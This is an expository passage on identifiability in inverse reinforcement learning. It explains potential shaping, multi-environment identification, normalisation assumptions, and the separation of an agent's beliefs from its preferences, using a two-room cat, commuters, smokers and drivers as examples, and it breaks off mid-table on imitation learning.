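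Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, which the agent can't influence. The ranking of policies, including which one is best, stays the same. Ng and colleagues described this change, called potential shaping, in 1999.

For the cat, let h(L) = 0 and h(R) = 10. The reward for moving from L then becomes −0.1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 8.9, and the other three rewards are calculated the same way.

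| State and action | True reward | Shifted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in L | 0 | 0 |
| Move from L | −0.1 | 8.9 |
| Stay in R | 1 | 0 |
| Move from R | 0 | −10 |

With the shifted reward, the cat earns 8.9 by going through the door and nothing afterwards. It stays in R because leaving gives a reward of −10, and going back through the door later would earn back only 8.01. So it still moves from L to R and stays there. The cat with the true reward does the same because it likes the radiator, whereas this cat likes going through the door and strongly dislikes leaving R.

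Suppose the door is now locked, so that moving from L leads back to L. A cat with the true reward stays put, provided it knows about the lock, because pushing gives a reward of −0.1 and achieves nothing. A cat with the shifted reward receives 8.9 every time it pushes, so it pushes forever. An engineer who built a robot cat with the shifted reward would see nothing wrong with it until someone locked the door.

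The 8.9 includes 9 points for arriving in R, but the cat never arrives if the door is locked. The learner could try to avoid this problem by making the reward depend on the next state as well as on the state and the action. The shaping term for a failed push would then be 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, which leaves the true cost of 0.1. Ng and colleagues stated their result for rewards of this form, where shaping leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment.

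But this only moves the problem to the reward for a failed push. While the door is open, a push never leads back to L, so the data place no limit on that reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls this second freedom S′-redistribution. The learner can change the rewards of individual transitions as long as the average for each state and action stays the same, and can give impossible transitions any reward.

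### An exactly optimal agent reveals less

If the learner sees only the best action in each state, potential shaping is one of many ambiguities. Suppose staying in R were worth x instead of 1. The cat would still move from L as long as 9x is more than 0.1, so it behaves the same whether the radiator is worth 0.02 or 1,000. The learner could also explain the cat's behaviour by awarding 1 point for whatever he saw it do and 0 for everything else. As in games, he could multiply all the rewards by the same positive number, or set them all to zero.

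A noisy agent is more informative, as it was in the slot machine and game examples. In the standard model, which also described Kang's two couriers, the agent picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ). Here Q is the reward for the action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, and λ is the amount of noise. If λ is 1, the cat moves from L 66% of the time and stays in R 85% of the time. If the radiator were worth only 0.02, these figures would be 49% and 52%. The frequencies show how strong the cat's preferences are, but only relative to the noise, because doubling both λ and all the rewards would leave the frequencies unchanged.

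Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove exactly what a noisy policy π leaves open. Pick any number v(s) for each state. Then there is exactly one reward function,

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

that produces the policy π and makes v(s) the value of being in state s. All the rewards that fit the policy therefore differ only by potential shaping. They also count the unknowns. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. The cat has four rewards and two observable frequencies, and the missing two numbers are h(L) and h(R).

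If v is zero everywhere and λ is 1, the formula gives a reward equal to the logarithm of the policy. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) use this reward as a convenient stand-in for the true one in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. It fits the cat's behaviour perfectly, with values of −0.42 for moving from L, −1.07 for staying in L, −0.16 for staying in R and −1.92 for moving from R.

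A learner who took this stand-in literally would predict the same policy in every environment. Every state has a value of 0 wherever the actions lead, so the cat would have no reason to care where it ends up. With the door locked, the learner would expect the cat to keep pushing 66% of the time. The true figure is 47.5%, slightly under half because pushing carries a small penalty. Using the shifted reward instead, the learner would expect 99.99%.

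Inverse reinforcement learning can fit the data perfectly and still produce only a copy of the behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, with unlimited data from one environment, a standard method of fitting rewards is equivalent to searching by maximum likelihood among the policies that those rewards produce. Looking for a reward adds something only if the learner knows something about its form or wants to use it in another environment.

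### Which uses of a reward survive

Skalse and colleagues suggest judging an ambiguity in the reward by how the reward will be used. A use is safe if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer. The next table applies this test to the exactly optimal cat.

| Question | True reward | Shifted reward |
|---|---|---|
| What does the cat do in L with the door open? | Moves | Moves |
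| In L, how much better is it to move and then stay in R than never to move? | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| In R, how much better is it to stay for ever than to leave for good? | 10 | 10 |
| Which room is the better one to start in? | R, by 1.1 | L, by 8.9 |
| What does the cat do in L with the door locked? | Stays | Pushes for ever |
| What would it do in L if it cared only about the present? | Stays | Moves |

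The answers agree in the first three rows. As van der Laan and colleagues prove for noisy agents, a learner can find the difference in value between any two policies without knowing the reward, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. The learner can also predict what the agent will do after an option is removed, for example when a hospital stops offering a treatment. The locked door is different because, although the cat can still choose to move, the action now leads somewhere else.

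The fourth row is a problem for economists who want to measure welfare, because the learner can't even tell which room the cat would rather start in. Skalse and Abate (2024) make a similar distinction in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Someone needs to know an agent's true preferences to understand its motives, but not to imitate it.

Rawat and Rust give a similar example to the locked door, with more serious consequences. A self-driving car learns its reward from drivers in a city. If it hasn't separated what the drivers want from how city traffic reacts, it may do well in the city and fail in the countryside.

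### Watching again with the door locked

The learner can solve this problem by watching the noisy cat with the door unlocked and with it locked. When the door is locked, both actions in L lead back to L, so future rewards can't affect the cat's choice. The cat pushes 47.5% of the time, and log(0.475/0.525) is −0.1, so moving from L must be worth 0.1 less than staying there.

With the door open, the same calculation gives log(0.659/0.341), or 0.66. The difference of 0.76 must come from the future. Dividing this by the discount factor, the learner finds that being in R is worth 0.84 more to the cat than being in L. He can put this value into Cao and colleagues' formula to recover all four rewards, except for the same constant added to all of them. As with the slot machines, that constant doesn't affect any choice.

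Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general if the two environments are different enough. Two discount factors in the same environment can also be enough. A cat that cared only about the present would behave in L just as the ordinary cat does with the door locked, so a learner could watch an impatient cat instead of locking the door. This requires the two cats to have the same tastes and differ only in patience, which seems a strong assumption for cats and a stronger one for people.

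It isn't obvious from the definition whether two environments are different enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into one a computer can check. They build a table of numbers from the two transition laws and discount factors, with two columns for each state. The table's rank is its number of linearly independent columns. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is one less than the total number of columns. For the cat with the door open and locked, the table has four columns and rank three, so the learner can recover the reward up to a constant. The test extends to any number of agents, whom Rolland and colleagues call experts.

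They also found a common situation in which no number of experts is enough. Suppose the sun shines into the house on some days, whatever the cat does, and the cat enjoys it equally in either room. Like the poachers' general dislike of hill patrols, this pleasure never affects a choice. The same is true whenever part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, as the weather or the stock market does for most agents. The ambiguity does no harm as long as the cat has no influence over the sunlight, but it would begin to matter if the cat learned to open the curtains.

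Rolland and colleagues also consider an easier problem than identifying the true reward. They give a condition under which any reward that fits the behaviour of two experts leads to the best policy in a particular third environment.

Even when a pair of environments passes the rank test, the learner may need an unrealistic amount of data. Suppose that instead of being locked, the door jams on one push in a hundred. The normal door and the jamming door together pass the test. But the jamming reduces the share of occasions on which the cat tries to move by only 0.05 percentage points. The learner would need about ten million of the cat's choices just to notice this, and more to measure it well. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that small errors in the estimated policies can turn into large errors in the reward unless the two environments differ in ways that matter to the agent.

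### Choosing where to watch

A learner who can arrange the environment can avoid such useless comparisons. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a psychologist who wants to know what motivates a mouse and can rebuild its maze as she likes. They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity, assuming that the agent is exactly optimal and that rewards depend only on the state.

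Experiments can't remove what Amin and Singh call representational ambiguity. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change what the mouse would do in any maze. Amin and Singh therefore set the worst state's reward to 0 and the best state's to 1. A mouse that cares about nothing is a harder case, because it may do anything, including exactly what a mouse with strong preferences would do. A method that always recognised indifferent mice would have to misjudge some of the others.

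The remaining ambiguity, called experimental ambiguity, comes from watching the agent in too few environments. Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can choose any transitions can remove it with a logarithmic number of experiments.

A simple maze shows why so few environments can be enough. The psychologist already knows that the mouse likes the chamber with cheese best and the empty chamber least. She wants to find the value of a chamber with a running wheel, on a scale where the empty chamber is 0 and the cheese is 1. She builds a maze with two exits. One leads permanently to the wheel, and the other leads permanently to the cheese with probability q and otherwise to the empty chamber. The mouse takes the first exit if the wheel is worth more than q. If she starts with q = 1/2 and then always sets q to the midpoint of the range that remains, each choice halves that range, so ten mazes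 locate the wheel's value to within a thousandth.

Few learners can choose any transitions they like. A robotics laboratory is limited to changes such as the weight of an object or the friction of a surface, and a driving simulator to changes such as the state of the road. Amin and Singh show that when only certain environments are available, picking the most informative one each time is close to optimal.

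*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for noisy agents and limited data. The method resembles the one Bergerault and colleagues proposed for the rangers. After a warm-up that goes through all the available environments in turn, the learner looks for the parts of the reward that he knows least well and that matter for behaviour in some environment on the list. He then asks for the next demonstration in the environment where he expects to learn most about those parts.

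Villin and colleagues judge an estimated reward by how much an agent trained on it loses in the worst of the available environments. After n rounds, this loss is at most proportional to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, however many environments there are. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how noisy the expert is. If the learner is wrong about the noise, this adds an error that more demonstrations won't remove.

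More environments aren't always necessary, since some reveal more about the reward than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two small grid worlds that contain the same two kinds of square in different layouts. Even with unlimited feedback, a learner taught only in the first grid may learn a reward that fails in the second. If it is taught only in the second, it learns a reward that works in both.

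### Filling the gap with an assumption

Economists can rarely change an agent's environment and observe it again, so they usually supply the missing information with an assumption, which they call a normalisation. The most common one picks an "anchor" action in each state and assumes that its reward is known, typically zero. This provides the one missing number for each state, and the policy then determines all the other rewards.

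Suppose an economist studies the cat and assumes that staying put has zero reward in either room. The only shaping function that makes both of those rewards zero is h(L) = 0 and h(R) = 10, so she arrives at the shifted reward and predicts that the cat will push at a locked door for ever. If she had instead assumed that staying in L and moving from R have zero reward, she would have recovered the true reward. She can't choose between these assumptions by watching the cat, because its behaviour fits both perfectly. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous".

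Another common choice is to assume that the rewards in each state average zero. For the cat, this makes moving from L worth about 0.2 and staying there worth about −0.2, which again predicts endless pushing. Van der Laan and colleagues show how to use any assumption that fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy. If somebody has recorded rewards for actions chosen by that policy, the learner can estimate the average from those data instead of assuming it.

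Some anchors are more plausible than others. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang of people who read fiction in instalments and decide after each one whether to go on. The researchers use giving up as the anchor, assuming that it is worth nothing and that no further rewards follow. They must still assume that giving up is worth the same after a good chapter as after a bad one, but zero is a much more natural value for giving up than for lying next to a radiator.

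Restricting the form of the reward can also remove the ambiguity. Justin Fu and colleagues assumed that the reward depends only on the state and that every action has a fixed result. Their method fits a reward and a shaping function side by side, so that the shaping function absorbs whatever belongs to the particular environment. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot called an ant, and disabled two of its legs after the learning was over. With the reward from their method, the ant developed a new way of crawling. An ant trained with an imitation method that doesn't separate the two parts failed completely. (Their guarantee wouldn't cover the cat, whose reward depends on what it does as well as on where it is.)

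The best evidence that such assumptions can work comes from field experiments. Rawat and Rust cite two studies, one by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin and the other by Lee and colleagues, in which researchers estimated people's preferences from a control group alone and then correctly predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour. The treatment acts as a second environment, used only to check the estimates. A correct prediction supports the assumptions for that kind of change, but other rewards might have led to an equally good prediction for this change and would lead to different predictions for another.

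### Predicting routes on the same roads

Many people who use inverse reinforcement learning never change the environment, so they avoid most of this trouble. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a Google Maps model of which routes people prefer. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how a team at Google estimated the model from 110 million trips on a road network with about 200 million states. Each state is a stretch of road and each action is a turn. The model has 360 million parameters, most of them adjustments to individual stretches of road.

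The team split two weeks of trips by date, fitted the model to one half and tested it on the other. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. The older method, which looks for the fastest route and adds hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads, predicted 43% of the driving routes correctly. The new model predicted 50%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters, where the team had data from fewer places, the relative gain was 24.1%.

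They acknowledge in a footnote that many rewards could have produced the same trips, and that their method has to choose one. For this purpose, it hardly matters which one it chooses. On a road map, h works like a system of charges and refunds in which drivers pay h for the stretch of road they leave and get back h for the one they enter. Every route between the same two places then changes by the same total, so the best route is still the best. This is true for every pair of places, even when a road closes, because a closure only removes options.

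If copying drivers is enough, the team could in principle have learned the policy directly, without a reward. They preferred the reward because it is more compact. Which way to turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a policy needs a separate entry for each destination, while a single reward for each stretch of road works for all of them. Google can calculate these rewards once, store them, and find the best path with an ordinary fast search whenever somebody asks for directions.

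The same model would be less reliable if the roads changed. A new bridge has no past trips, so the learner would have to guess its reward from features such as its length and speed limit. If the rewards of the surrounding roads contained some unknown h, the bridge would look too attractive or not attractive enough compared with them. When the team tested models trained in one region on trips in another, the predictions got worse. They attributed this to differences in local taste, which may well be right. But a reward that had absorbed peculiarities of the local roads would also do worse elsewhere, and the test can't distinguish the two explanations.

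A learned reward can reflect errors in the map as well as drivers' preferences, as an example from Nottingham shows. The map wrongly marked a stretch of road as private property because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. The older method therefore sent people on a long, narrow detour. Drivers went through the gate, so the new model learned a large bonus for that stretch, which cancelled the penalty and made the predicted route correct. The bonus made up for the map error and did not mean that drivers especially liked that stretch. If someone corrected the map and kept the bonus, the model would send drivers that way more often than they would like.

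## Separating what an agent wants from what it believes

The Nottingham drivers were right about the gate and the map was wrong, but agents often have false beliefs. The cat knew where every action led and chose the best plan or one nearly as good. A learner who can't assume this of an agent has to infer its beliefs and habits of reasoning as well as its goal, all from the same behaviour.

### The price of an umbrella

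A kiosk at a railway station hires out umbrellas at a price that changes daily. One commuter thinks there is a 20% chance of rain on her walk to work, and getting wet would be as bad for her as losing 10 coins. An umbrella saves her 0.2 × 10 = 2 coins on average, so she hires one whenever the price is below 2. Another commuter puts the chance of rain at 40%, but getting wet would be only as bad for him as losing 5 coins. An umbrella saves him 0.4 × 5 = 2 coins on average, so he makes the same choice as she does at every price. Someone who saw only their hire records couldn't tell which of them thinks rain is more likely and which minds getting wet more.

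The difference matters as soon as their beliefs change. Suppose both read and believe a forecast that puts the chance of rain at 30%. An umbrella is now worth 3 coins to her and 1.5 to him, so at a price of 2 she hires one and he doesn't.

The learner could also offer them a ticket that pays 1 coin if it rains. She would pay up to 0.2 coins for it and he would pay up to 0.4. These prices directly reveal their beliefs only if a coin is worth as much to them in the rain as in the dry. A third commuter thinks the chance of rain is 25%, but a coin is worth twice as much to her on a wet day, when she may need a taxi. She would also pay up to 0.4 coins for the ticket.

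More bets of this kind don't help. In the standard theory, an agent values an option at

Σ p(s) u(s, x(s)),

where p(s) is the probability she gives to state s, x(s) is what the option gives her in that state, and u is its utility to her there. Take any other probabilities q(s) that are positive wherever p(s) is, and replace the utility by

u′(s, x) = u(s, x) × p(s)/q(s).

Her choices depend only on the product of probability and utility in each state. That product is unchanged, so every option keeps its value. For the third commuter, changing the chance of rain from 25% to 40% means a coin must be worth 1.25 to her in either weather, which describes an ordinary person who thinks rain is fairly likely.

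In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known theory of how to recover both what an agent wants and what it believes from its choices. *Context-dependent Utilities* describes one of his postulates, which concerns options that give the same outcome in every state. If an agent prefers one such option to another given some event, she must prefer it given any other event. Savage proved that an agent who satisfies all his postulates has a unique probability for each event and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

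The third commuter satisfies this postulate, since she prefers more coins to fewer in any weather. Savage's method would still attribute to her a belief that the chance of rain is 40%. The probabilities are unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state, and we can't tell from her choices whether that is true of her.

Baccelli (2019) concludes that watching an agent who can influence the events she bets on does not, in general, solve the problem. For example, leaving home early might reduce the chance of being caught in the rain. If both of the first two commuters believe that it halves the chance, leaving early is worth 1 coin to each of them, and the learner still can't tell them apart. If both believe that it lowers the chance by 10 percentage points, leaving early is worth 1 coin to her and 0.5 to him, but the learner must already know that they believe this. Agents who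 depart from the standard theory may be easier to understand. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* shows that choices often do determine both beliefs and utilities when people don't know the odds and don't simply maximise expected utility.

### When ignorance looks like a preference

A woman walks to a cafe and finds it closed. A learner that assumes she knew the opening hours will conclude that she wanted a walk. The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans use this example to show how a wrong guess about what an agent knows leads to a wrong conclusion about what the agent wants. An app that relied on this conclusion might suggest a longer route next time, even though she would rather have known that the cafe was closed. Telling her before she sets out would show whether she wanted a walk or a drink, because someone who wanted a drink would stay at home or go elsewhere.

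They give several more examples. A person who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. A person who keeps forgetting her password may appear to enjoy resetting it. The learner can also be misled by his own mistakes about what an agent can do. If he thinks she could have done something that was impossible for her, he may infer that she strongly wanted to avoid it.

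The learner can also misjudge how an agent reasons. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work has a utility of −1 for her, and finishing brings a reward R, minus a small penalty for each day of delay. A perfectly rational agent would do the task on the first day or never, but she does it on the last possible day.

Two learners tried to infer R from her choices. The first assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, he was very confident that finishing wasn't worth the work to her. When she finally did it, he decided her choices must have been mostly noise, and his estimate of R went back to about where it had started. The second learner allowed for the possibility that she gave too much weight to the present, and he never became confident that she didn't care.

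A learner may not detect such mistakes by checking his predictions. Suppose a student spends 99 days on boring exercises to pass an exam on day 100. A learner who thinks she enjoys boring exercises predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. One who understands that she wants to pass can predict it less accurately if he is slightly wrong about how she plans to do so.

The second learner infers beliefs, biases and preferences together, as does the model in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016). The agents in that paper may have false beliefs, and may divide the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, an agent takes $100 now rather than $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

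In one test, an agent eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. On the way to the cafe, she takes a long route that avoids passing a doughnut shop. A learner that allows only for random mistakes infers that she prefers doughnuts. The new model allows for the possibility that she is avoiding temptation, and gives a 59% probability that she prefers the cafe. Evans and colleagues asked 50 people the same question, and 54% chose the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. This agrees with the model but is also consistent with an even split. The agent was imaginary, so nobody could check whether the model or the people were right.

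If the long route passes a noodle shop that has closed, she may also have wanted noodles and gone to the cafe when she couldn't get them. People who saw this version of the route often gave that explanation, and the model produced it too. People and the model could identify the likely explanations from one walk, but they needed more evidence to choose between them.

### Every reward fits every policy

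These learners knew which mistakes to allow for. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner can infer if he assumes nothing about how the agent reasons. They use the word "planner" for everything that turns a reward function into behaviour, including the agent's biases and mistakes. An agent with planner p and reward R has the policy p(R). The learner knows the policy and has to split it into p and R.

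Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Someone who sees only the smoking could explain it in at least four ways.

| How she chooses | What she wants | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | To smoke | Bring cigarettes |
| Always takes the worst action | Not to smoke | Take the cigarettes away |
| Follows a fixed routine | Nothing | Anything |
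| Gives in to temptation | To quit | Help her quit |

The first three rows fit any behaviour. A learner can always say that an agent is fully rational and wants to do exactly what she does, that she is fully anti-rational and wants the opposite, or that she has no preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the stronger result that every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy.

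A helper can therefore do very badly. Suppose he must either supply cigarettes or withhold them, and one choice is worth 1 to her and the other −1. Whichever he chooses, his losses under the two possible reward functions add up to 2. Her behaviour is the same under both, so by the two-point bound his expected loss is at least 1 under one of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is a reward function under which his regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

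Locking the door solved the problem of potential shaping for the cat, but it doesn't help here. Imagine a second cat that hates warmth and always carries out the plan it likes least. The worst plan for a cat that hates warmth is the best plan for one that loves it, so the two cats behave identically with the door open or locked, and in any other house. Armstrong and Mindermann write −p for the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

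−p(−R) = p(R)

in every environment. A new environment gives the learner more of the policy, but Armstrong and Mindermann assume that he knows all of it from the start.

### Simple explanations can still be wrong

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule can't be relied on to find the true planner and reward. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both.

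Any program that describes a planner and a reward also contains the policy, since a computer can run the planner on the reward. So such a program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. But adding a few instructions to the policy's program is enough to describe an agent who wants nothing and just follows the policy, or one who wants to do exactly what she does. These explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. The anti-rational version of the true explanation is also nearly as simple as the true one, because it only reverses two signs.

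Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is much longer, but they call this a conjecture. To separate an agent's goal from her biases, the learner has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation of what these people wanted would have to include what the chocolate was worth to them without the digits. Their behaviour doesn't contain that number, so including it makes the explanation longer.

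This argument is plausible but not conclusive. If goals and biases produce behaviour, the true planner and reward might be the shortest way to describe it. The alternatives would then be slightly longer, because they would have to add something to the true explanation. Under a standard simplicity rule, each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability, so ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less likely. But the lengths depend on the programming language. Another reasonable language might add a few bits to the true explanation instead, so the choice of language could determine whether a learner concludes that a smoker wants cigarettes or hates them.

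A similar argument seems to apply to physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, but a law could instead ignore the initial conditions and always produce the same history. It would be only slightly longer than the usual explanation, because it could contain that explanation. This similarity is some reason to suspect that the argument requires too much of Occam's razor. But while physicists can mostly ignore the odd law because it predicts the same events, the equivalent problem matters to a helper, because two explanations that predict the same smoking call for opposite actions from him.

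### Assuming that people are fairly sensible

People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they didn't get from watching behaviour. They call these normative assumptions because they define what counts as acting sensibly. They don't think the lack of proof for such assumptions is a reason to avoid them, and they hope that a few weak ones would let a learner infer the rest from data.

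The learner can rule out the strangest explanations by assuming only that people get what they want more often than they would by choosing at random. This excludes the smoker who always takes the worst action and the one who wants nothing. It leaves the two explanations that people argue about, which are that the smoker wants to smoke, or that she wants to quit but usually gives in to temptation. The second remains possible only if she resists more often than she would by choosing at random.

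To choose between them, the learner needs more detailed assumptions about how people reason, which are harder to defend. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, and it misled the first learner about the woman with the paper. Asking people what is rational doesn't always help, because they disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people gave different answers about which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

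Another approach is to look at how the agent reaches its decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and be judging by the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be judging by his confidence, which suggests that he has the better hand.

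If Alice were a computer program, the learner could read the program to see which information she used. One version of her estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. But this works only if the parts of the program mean what their labels suggest, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain. It would be easier to watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. Calling with a winning hand would suggest she wanted the money, as long as the learner assumes she isn't trying to lose it.

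### When the learner knows one side

An agent's goal is much easier to separate from its beliefs when the learner has good independent evidence about either one. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers a learner that knows the probabilities. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treatment has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and waiting has an expected loss of q(1 − c), so the doctor should treat whenever q is at least c.

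A learner who knows each patient's probability q can find c by looking for the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the learner needs on the order of 100 decisions to find c to within 0.01. If every case is clear-cut, the learner can't find c, because every doctor would make the same decisions. Uncertainty about the patients therefore helps the learner, which surprised Laidlaw and Russell.

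They also show that the learner can sometimes recover c exactly even when the doctor's decisions aren't optimal. For example, the doctor may ignore one test result but otherwise choose the best possible rule. If the learner knows which result the doctor ignores, he can work out q without it and look for the threshold as before. Under further conditions, he can find c without knowing in advance which result the doctor ignores.

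If an agent misjudges probabilities, a learner can draw the wrong conclusion about what it wants. Suppose a doctor has c = 0.2, so she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If she believes that every patient's risk is half of what it really is, she starts treating when the true risk reaches 40%. A learner who assumes that she knows the true risks will conclude that c is 0.4, and that she considers a missed heart attack only 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

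In tennis, we know the players' goal but not their beliefs. Rawat and Rust point out that a learner usually has far more unknowns than data. Even if he knew all of the two-room cat's rewards, he would have to use two observed frequencies to work out four probabilities describing where the cat thinks its actions lead. He would therefore also need to restrict the form of the cat's beliefs.

Their example of a case where both are reasonable is *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024), a study of professional players that Rust co-wrote. Anderson and colleagues assume that a server wants only to win the service game. The server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. The learner doesn't know how likely the server thinks each serve is to land in, or how likely he thinks he is to win the rally if it does. These beliefs can vary with the score and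 with recent serves, but Anderson and colleagues describe them all with 32 numbers.

As in matching pennies, a server who keeps mixing directions must think they are about equally good, unless his choices are very noisy. The match records show that the directions were not equally good for most of the players. Anderson and colleagues calculate that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to about 92% by always choosing the best direction, if Djokovic had not adapted. They conclude that the players' main problem was mistaken beliefs rather than poor planning.

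Even when the goal is known, the inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead the learner assumes a player plans. Nadal won 79% of his service games against Roger Federer. The best-fitting beliefs imply that he would win only 64% if the learner assumes he planned for the whole game, and 81% if the learner assumes he thought only about the current point. Shorter planning usually fit the data better, since planning for the whole game gave the best fit for only one of the ten pairings that Anderson and colleagues examined in detail. But their method uses the same probabilities to explain both the serves and the results, so the estimates are a compromise between what a player seemed to believe and what happened.

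A learner who knows neither what an agent wants nor what it believes can sometimes separate the two by asking a different kind of question. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider a person who compares short clips of a robot's behaviour and wants the robot to reach a treasure quickly. She may prefer a clip in which it moves left, away from the treasure, because she wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of the grid reappears on the right. A learner who assumes that this person understands the grid will infer that she wants the robot at the left edge.

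Marklund and Van Roy instead give each clip the score

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T).

The first terms are the rewards during the clip, and V is the value the person expects to follow from its final state. Her mistake about the edge affects V but not the rewards. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels, so her choice between them depends only on the rewards. Comparing clips that start in different states also removes the ambiguity from potential shaping.

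The reward recovered in this way provably matches the person's goal even if her beliefs are wrong, as long as she judges clips by imagining how each would continue, using one consistent picture of the world, and believes that nothing in a clip permanently affects the future. In a test, two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but one of them believed that the robot could pass through walls. From about 15,000 of either person's comparisons, the learner recovered their shared goal with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. These comparisons excluded pairs of clips that ended in the same state, and learning was faster when only such pairs were used.

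The simulated people chose their moves by the same formula that the learner assumed, but real people may not. Someone might judge each move by how good it is in its situation, without adding up rewards and future value. If she also had false beliefs about the grid, the method could infer the wrong goal.

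## Imitating a driver who sees more than the imitator

A learner who only wants to act as well as the agent may not need to know her goals or beliefs. He can record what she does in each situation and do the same. Engineers call this behavioural cloning. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) prove in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* that it works if he sees everything she acts on. Often he doesn't. For example, drone footage of a motorway, filmed from above, doesn't show the tail lights that drivers react to. A learner who copies those drivers may do much worse than they do, even if he has unlimited recordings and matches exactly how often they take each action in each recorded situation.

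### What an average leaves out

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes drivers who hear a weather forecast and slow down for ice that nobody can see. Suppose there is ice on 10% of mornings, and the drivers go slowly on exactly those mornings. A learner without the forecast sees only that they go slowly on 10% of mornings. If he copies this frequency, he goes slowly on a random 10% of mornings, so he drives too fast on 90% of the icy ones. Going slowly every day would be safer, but he can't learn that from the frequencies.

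In Zhang and colleagues' tail-light example, the drone records a variable Z, which summarises the speeds and positions of the cars, but misses the tail light L. Z and L are each 0 or 1, and L is equally likely to be either whatever Z is. The right action is 1 when Z and L are equal and 0 when they differ. The driver sees both, so she always takes the right action and scores 1. In the recordings she takes each action half the time for either value of Z, so a learner who copies her scores 0.5 on average. Any other rule based on Z alone would also score 0.5.

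### The same recordings from two environments

The learner may not even know whether the driver's actions caused her success. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* shows this with a fair coin Z that only the driver sees. She sets her action A equal to Z. In one environment the outcome Y equals A, and in the other it equals Z.

Suppose the coin represents a traffic report. When traffic is light (Z = 1), the driver takes a toll road (A = 1), and otherwise she takes the ordinary road. Y = 1 means that she arrives on time. In the first environment, she is on time exactly when she takes the toll road. In the second, she is on time whenever traffic is light, whichever road she takes.

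| | Outcome equals A | Outcome equals Z |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded: toll road, on time | 50% of days | 50% of days |
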